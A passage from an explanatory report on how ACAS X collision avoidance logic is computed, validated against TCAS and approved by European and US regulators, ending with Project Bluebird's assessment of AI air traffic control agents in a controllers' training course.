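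If 10% of crews ignore every advisory, at least 10% of encounters in which two aircraft are flying straight towards a collision will end in an NMAC, which is more than the proved limit of 6.05%. The proof is correct, but it applies only to crews who respond as the model assumes.

Katz and colleagues' method could also cover crews who ignore every advisory if the state recorded whether the crew responds at all. This would at most double the number of cells. The limit would then be at least the share of crews who never respond, and that share has to come from recorded flights.

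## How aviation approves automated avoidance

Aviation authorities have already accepted one automated system that allows for uncertain outcomes, ACAS X, whose prototypes Lee and colleagues stress-tested. Its airliner version, ACAS Xa, is an approved alternative to TCAS. Like TCAS, it acts in the last minute before a possible collision, when air traffic control has failed to keep the aircraft apart.

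TCAS bases its advisories on a single predicted future. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then issues the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb while a controller told them to descend. They descended and hit an aircraft whose crew was following its own TCAS advisory to descend. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) notes that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing the second crew's advisory. Engineers later corrected that fault, but making TCAS robust to pilots' behaviour in general required a new design.

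### The model behind ACAS X

ACAS X treats an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) lists five state variables for the version that gives vertical advice: the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. That time replaces all the horizontal positions and speeds, which a climb or descent hardly changes. Adding four variables with ten values each would make the table of states 10,000 times larger.

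The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. The transition probabilities cover two main sources of uncertainty. The other aircraft's vertical acceleration is random, following a normal distribution with mean zero, and the pilot responds after a random delay.

The delay follows a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of responding in each second. The state therefore does not have to record how long the pilot has been waiting. If that chance were one in five, the average delay would be five seconds, 3.5% of pilots would still not have responded after 15 seconds, and 0.1% after 30. Such a model represents slow pilots well, but hardly any of its pilots ignore an advisory altogether. It still improves on a fixed delay. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response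 Models* that logic optimised for one fixed response can become less safe when pilots deviate from it.

The designers set a large penalty for a collision and small penalties for issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. As with the penalty K for an agent that directs A and B, the ratio between these penalties determines how cautious the system is.

### Working backwards from a collision

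Dynamic programming finds the cheapest action in every state, starting at the moment when the aircraft meet and working backwards:

cost of an action = cost of the advisory + average over next states of (cost of the best action there)

Suppose A and B will reach the crossing point at the same time, and A carries the system. Time passes in steps of eight seconds, and height differences are multiples of 200 feet. The penalty is 1,000 for meeting at the same height and 1 for each step with an advisory. In a step without an advisory, the height difference has a 50% chance of staying the same and a 25% chance of changing by 200 feet in each direction. A climb advisory has a 60% chance of raising A by 200 feet relative to B, a 20% chance of raising it by 400 feet, and a 20% chance of not raising it, because the pilot may respond late. A descend advisory lowers A by the same amounts with the same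 probabilities.

| A's height above B | Best action 8 seconds before meeting | Best action 16 seconds before meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 feet | Climb or descend (cost 201) | Climb or descend (cost 41.8) |
| 200 feet | Climb (cost 1) | Climb (cost 1.2) |
| 400 feet | No advisory (cost 0) | No advisory (cost 0.25) |

At equal height with eight seconds left, doing nothing has an average cost of 500. A climb has an average cost of 201, which is 1 for the advisory plus 20% of 1,000. The costs in the last column are calculated from those in the middle one.

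At 400 feet with 16 seconds left, the system waits. A has a 25% chance of drifting to 200 feet above B, where an advisory would still solve the problem for a penalty of 1. Waiting therefore carries an average penalty of 0.25, compared with 1 for an immediate advisory. At 200 feet, waiting would carry an average penalty of about 51, because A might drift to B's height and incur the penalty of 201.

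The real calculation works the same way on a larger scale. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that it covers up to 10 million states, takes ten minutes on one processor thread of an ordinary desktop computer, and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. The calculation accounts for every possible sequence of random events in the model without listing each one.

One result surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When both aircraft are level at nearly the same height and some time remains, the best action can be to wait until it is clear which will end up higher, because an early advisory might send a pilot the wrong way and need reversing. In a simplified version where pilots always take five seconds to respond, the system also gives no advisory in the last five seconds, because it would come too late to help.

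### Consulting the table in flight

The table assumes that the system knows the state exactly, but its sensors are imperfect. Every second, ACAS X estimates how probable each of several states is. It then averages the costs of each action over those states and picks the action with the lowest average:

average cost of action a = sum over states s of (probability of s × cost of a in s)

Suppose that, 16 seconds before the aircraft meet, there is a 70% chance that A is 200 feet above B and a 30% chance that they are at the same height. The average penalty is 13.4 for a climb, 65.8 for no advisory and 97.9 for a descent, so the system tells A to climb.

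This separates outcome uncertainty, which the table already accounts for, from observation error, which the system handles during flight. It is an approximation because the costs in the table were calculated as if the system will know the exact state from the next step onwards.

ACAS X also adds some penalties during flight, for example to discourage descents near the ground. If both aircraft carry a system, one chooses first and tells the other not to climb or not to descend. A large penalty then rules out incompatible advisories. Reviewers therefore have to examine these penalties as well as the table.

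### A computed policy

Dynamic programming produces the ACAS X table by calculating the results of each action from probabilities that the designers specified, rather than by trial and error. *ACAS X*, an overview from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, nonetheless describes the system as machine learning.

Reviewers can question each assumption behind the table, such as the distribution of pilots' delays, before anyone computes it. They can repeat the calculation and should get the same numbers. They can also plot the best action across a range of heights and times, and ask pilots about any odd region. The calculation treats rare states the same way as common ones, so a collision that would almost never occur in a training batch still has its full effect on the table.

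The table also simplifies installation. Manufacturers of TCAS had to translate a complex set of rules into code, but every manufacturer of ACAS X can load the same table, and an update can be just a new table.

The method still depends on the designers' judgement. They had to choose the penalties for alerts and reversals, and they spent 15 months simulating the system and adjusting its logic. A table can also be optimal for a model that leaves out something important. The 2012 prototype issued 10,363 advisories in simulated approaches to parallel runways, compared with 7,580 for TCAS, because its model did not include such approaches. Once reviewers notice an error like this, they can trace it to a missing assumption.

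### The risk ratio and the encounters behind it

The main safety measure for collision avoidance systems is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system / probability of an NMAC without it

An NMAC here means the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in an NMAC without the system. If the system fails to prevent 30 of them and causes 10 in other encounters, the risk ratio is 4%. Evaluators report these two parts separately, as unresolved and induced risk.

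Real NMACs are too rare to provide enough test cases, so evaluators generate encounters from a statistical model of recorded traffic. According to Katz and colleagues, the American models that preceded ACAS X used nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States. One part of such a model samples the starting situation, and another samples each aircraft's next movement given its present one. The model must preserve relationships between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes.

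EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes a European model that analysts built from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data. They first removed the effects of recorded TCAS advisories, because otherwise the simulated aircraft would already be avoiding each other. They also set the horizontal miss distance in every safety encounter below 500 feet, so that only vertical separation could prevent an NMAC. This concentrates the simulation on dangerous cases, as importance sampling does. The encounters represented about 30 billion flight hours.

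The table compares ACAS Xa with the current version of TCAS. The first row comes from the simulated encounters, and the others from replayed radar recordings.

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio when pilots respond as advised | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Advisories issued | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters without a corrective advisory | 2 of 86 | 13 of 86 |

The lower end of the range for ACAS Xa applies when the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite-based position. When both aircraft carried a system and one pilot ignored the advisories, the risk with ACAS Xa was up to 47% lower than with TCAS.

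The large drop in advisories also matters for safety, because pilots who receive many needless alerts may start to ignore them. In encounters where one aircraft levels off 1,000 feet above or below another, as controllers intend, ACAS Xa issued 86% fewer advisories.

ACAS Xa was safer than TCAS overall, but TCAS was safer by a statistically significant amount between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a system and both pilots responded. In some of these encounters, ACAS Xa issued an instruction to level off only after crossing the other aircraft's altitude, which brought the two closer together. EUROCONTROL considered this acceptable because the added risk was about a tenth of the overall benefit.

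ACAS Xa also missed a criterion that European planners had marked as essential. It issued corrective advisories in only 85% of very close encounters, when the criterion required at least 95%. Expert groups accepted this because the encounters without advisories added little collision risk and the system issued far fewer alerts overall. Approval therefore depended on weighing results against each other, even where a written threshold existed.

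Risk ratios from different encounter models are not comparable. TCAS had a risk ratio of 4.9% in the European simulations but 9.0% in those of Kochenderfer and colleagues, where the ACAS X prototype had 4.8%. The ranking of the two systems within a study is more informative than either risk ratio alone, because each study ran both systems on the same encounters.

### How much depends on the pilot

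The simulated pilots in EUROCONTROL's study responded to a first advisory exactly as TCAS assumes, and to a second one after 2.5 seconds. A separate test included one pilot who never responded, but the study did not simulate any responses between these extremes. The simulations also left out wind, although wind affects vertical separation less than it affects a turn planned six minutes ahead.

The designers of ACAS X optimised it for random pilot delays, while the main European safety figures assume fixed delays. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) mentions a "typical" pilot model with a broader range of responses, as observed in real flights. Letting pilots' responses and sensor errors vary at random often raises the estimated risk, more so for ACAS Xa than for TCAS.

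A simple calculation shows how strongly the risk ratio depends on pilots. Suppose only A carries a system, with a risk ratio of 4.9% for TCAS or 3.7% for ACAS Xa when its crew responds. If 10% of crews never respond, and their encounters are as dangerous as the others, the risk ratios become

TCAS: 0.9 × 4.9% + 10% = 14.4%

ACAS Xa: 0.9 × 3.7% + 10% = 13.3%

The newer system's advantage falls from 24% to about 7%. If B also carries a system, that system's advisories can make up for A's lack of response, so the test with one unresponsive pilot is important.

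### Flight tests, standards and present status

Flight tests check things that a simulator may get wrong. During the development of ACAS Xa, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, which helped correct the simulation tools and revealed several performance problems. These flights could not establish the risk ratio, because even if 279 representative encounters had all ended safely, the failure rate could still have been about 1%. In a later nine-month evaluation, crews used the system on unscripted flights across the United States. The results led to changes in the traffic alerts, which warn of nearby aircraft without ordering a manoeuvre, and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

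Before a new system can be installed, regulators, manufacturers, pilots' and controllers' unions and aircraft operators agree on a performance standard through RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. The standard for ACAS X includes the logic as program code. The FAA then issues instructions for manufacturers, who must show that their equipment complies and that it works safely on each type of aircraft. EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1* (2019) revised the European standard after the first implementations exposed problems.

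In Europe, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* governs the use of collision avoidance systems. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed allowing aircraft to carry either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published the amending regulation on 18 February 2025. By April 2025, EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) listed TCAS version 7.1 and ACAS Xa/Xo as the only systems that meet the European mandate. Xo is an additional function of Xa for special operations, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways.

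Among the other variants, ACAS Xu is for large drones, sXu for small ones, and Xr for helicopters and air taxis. Xu can order turns as well as climbs and descents, because many drones cannot climb quickly enough. EASA regards Xa as the only variant with proven equivalence to TCAS in European airspace. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues still described Xr as a future system, and argued that the collision that January between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington showed the need for it.

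Testing continues after approval. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue an advisory, which lets authorities study how the equipment and the crew behaved. EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its operational life, partly because traffic changes. Its encounter model used recordings mostly from 2015 and 2016. EUROCONTROL also cites two faults in certified TCAS equipment that took more than a year to find and correct.

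### What regulators ask of learned systems

A learned policy is harder to approve because reviewers cannot recompute it from a short list of assumptions. Under EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, applicants should define an operating domain, provide evidence that the trained model is robust within it, and supply in-service data for a continuing safety assessment. That edition covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not reinforcement learning. In November 2025, EASA proposed similar but more formal specifications.

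The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes between systems that finish learning before approval and systems that keep learning in service, and recommends introducing AI gradually, starting with less critical uses. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have worked on a joint development standard, ARP6983/ED-324. A frozen policy for A and B would fit the FAA's approach better than one that updates itself after every flight.

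These documents are general, and none specifies how late a pilot may turn or how wrong the wind forecast may be. The table shows what an applicant seeking approval for an agent that directs A and B would therefore have to specify.

| Requirement | How it bears on uncertain outcomes | What the applicant has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Defined operating domain | It limits the winds, delays and traffic in which the agent may work | How wide the limits are, and how the agent detects that it has left them |
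| Evidence of robustness | The policy has to work under adverse conditions | Which disturbances to test, how they persist, and how many encounters to run |
| Monitoring in service | Real deviations can reveal errors in the simulator | What to record, and when to restrict or retrain the policy |

The rules for collision avoidance equipment are more specific. ICAO's standards define the five-second pilot response. Those standards and European law require advisories to be effective in encounters like the one over Überlingen, even if one crew does not follow its advisory. But manufacturers have some freedom in how their equipment tracks other aircraft, and they must show that their own tracking software works.

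An equivalent rule for air traffic control could require an agent to keep aircraft A and B apart when B's pilot ignores the first order. Without such a rule, an applicant could define an operating domain in which pilots always comply and test the agent thoroughly within it. The evidence would be sound but would omit one of the most important causes of lost separation.

### AI agents in a controllers' training course

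Air traffic control has no automated system comparable to ACAS X in operation. The FAA has introduced an AI tool, SMART, at airports around Washington (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). The FAA's AI system for en route centres leaves separation to human controllers.

Project Bluebird has tried assessing AI agents in the same way as trainee air traffic controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five-month basic course taught at NATS, the British air traffic control company. The course's content follows legal requirements. The agents' developers had access to about 30 practice exercises but not to the final exercises, which are also hidden from human trainees. All the exercises ran in the project's digital twin.

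Each agent controlled traffic in three final exercises of 30 minutes. An instructor watched each run, graded the agent on a four-point scale and explained the grades in a written report. A certified assessor then read the three reports together and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, an agent had to be satisfactory in every skill. The assessment did not cover radio communication or human factors, such as resilience after mistakes.

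Hawk follows rules that its developers derived from interviews with controllers, and Falcon searches for efficient routes with an optimisation algorithm, so neither agent had learned its policy. Both took the test in January 2025, and a revised Hawk took it again in August.

| Assessment | Skills that met the standard | Skills that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
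| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Hawk's developers used the instructors' reports to improve it. For example, they changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier, and its planning grade rose. But each assessment had only three exercises, so the results are weak evidence of how often either agent would make a rare mistake.

Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agree with each other. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, and it was about the same for agents as for humans. This is far better than chance, but a borderline agent could still pass with one instructor and fail with another.

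Falcon had no losses of separation but still failed on safety. Hawk had none either, but the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. The course requires plans that stay safe without further instructions, whatever the weather or the pilots' response times. An instructor could therefore fail an agent that turned B by only six degrees, just enough for 5 NM, because the aircraft would lose separation if the pilot responded slightly late.

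The assessment therefore covers outcome uncertainty mainly through the instructors' judgement. The digital twin can simulate wind, but users can switch it off for agents that cannot handle it, and Carvell and colleagues do not state whether the assessed runs included wind or pilots who responded late. They compared the twin's flight paths with recordings from the college's simulators, not real flights. In each of the three exercises, more than 92% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 NM and 500 feet of the recorded paths, and the researchers checked the rest by hand.

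An instructor can recognise a fragile plan after seeing it once, whereas it might take thousands of runs to reveal the weakness by counting losses of separation. But an instructor cannot estimate whether the plan would fail once in 1,000 encounters or once in a million. It would make sense to test a learned agent on the same exercises with many different winds and pilot delays, and to ask instructors to review the plans that came closest to failing.
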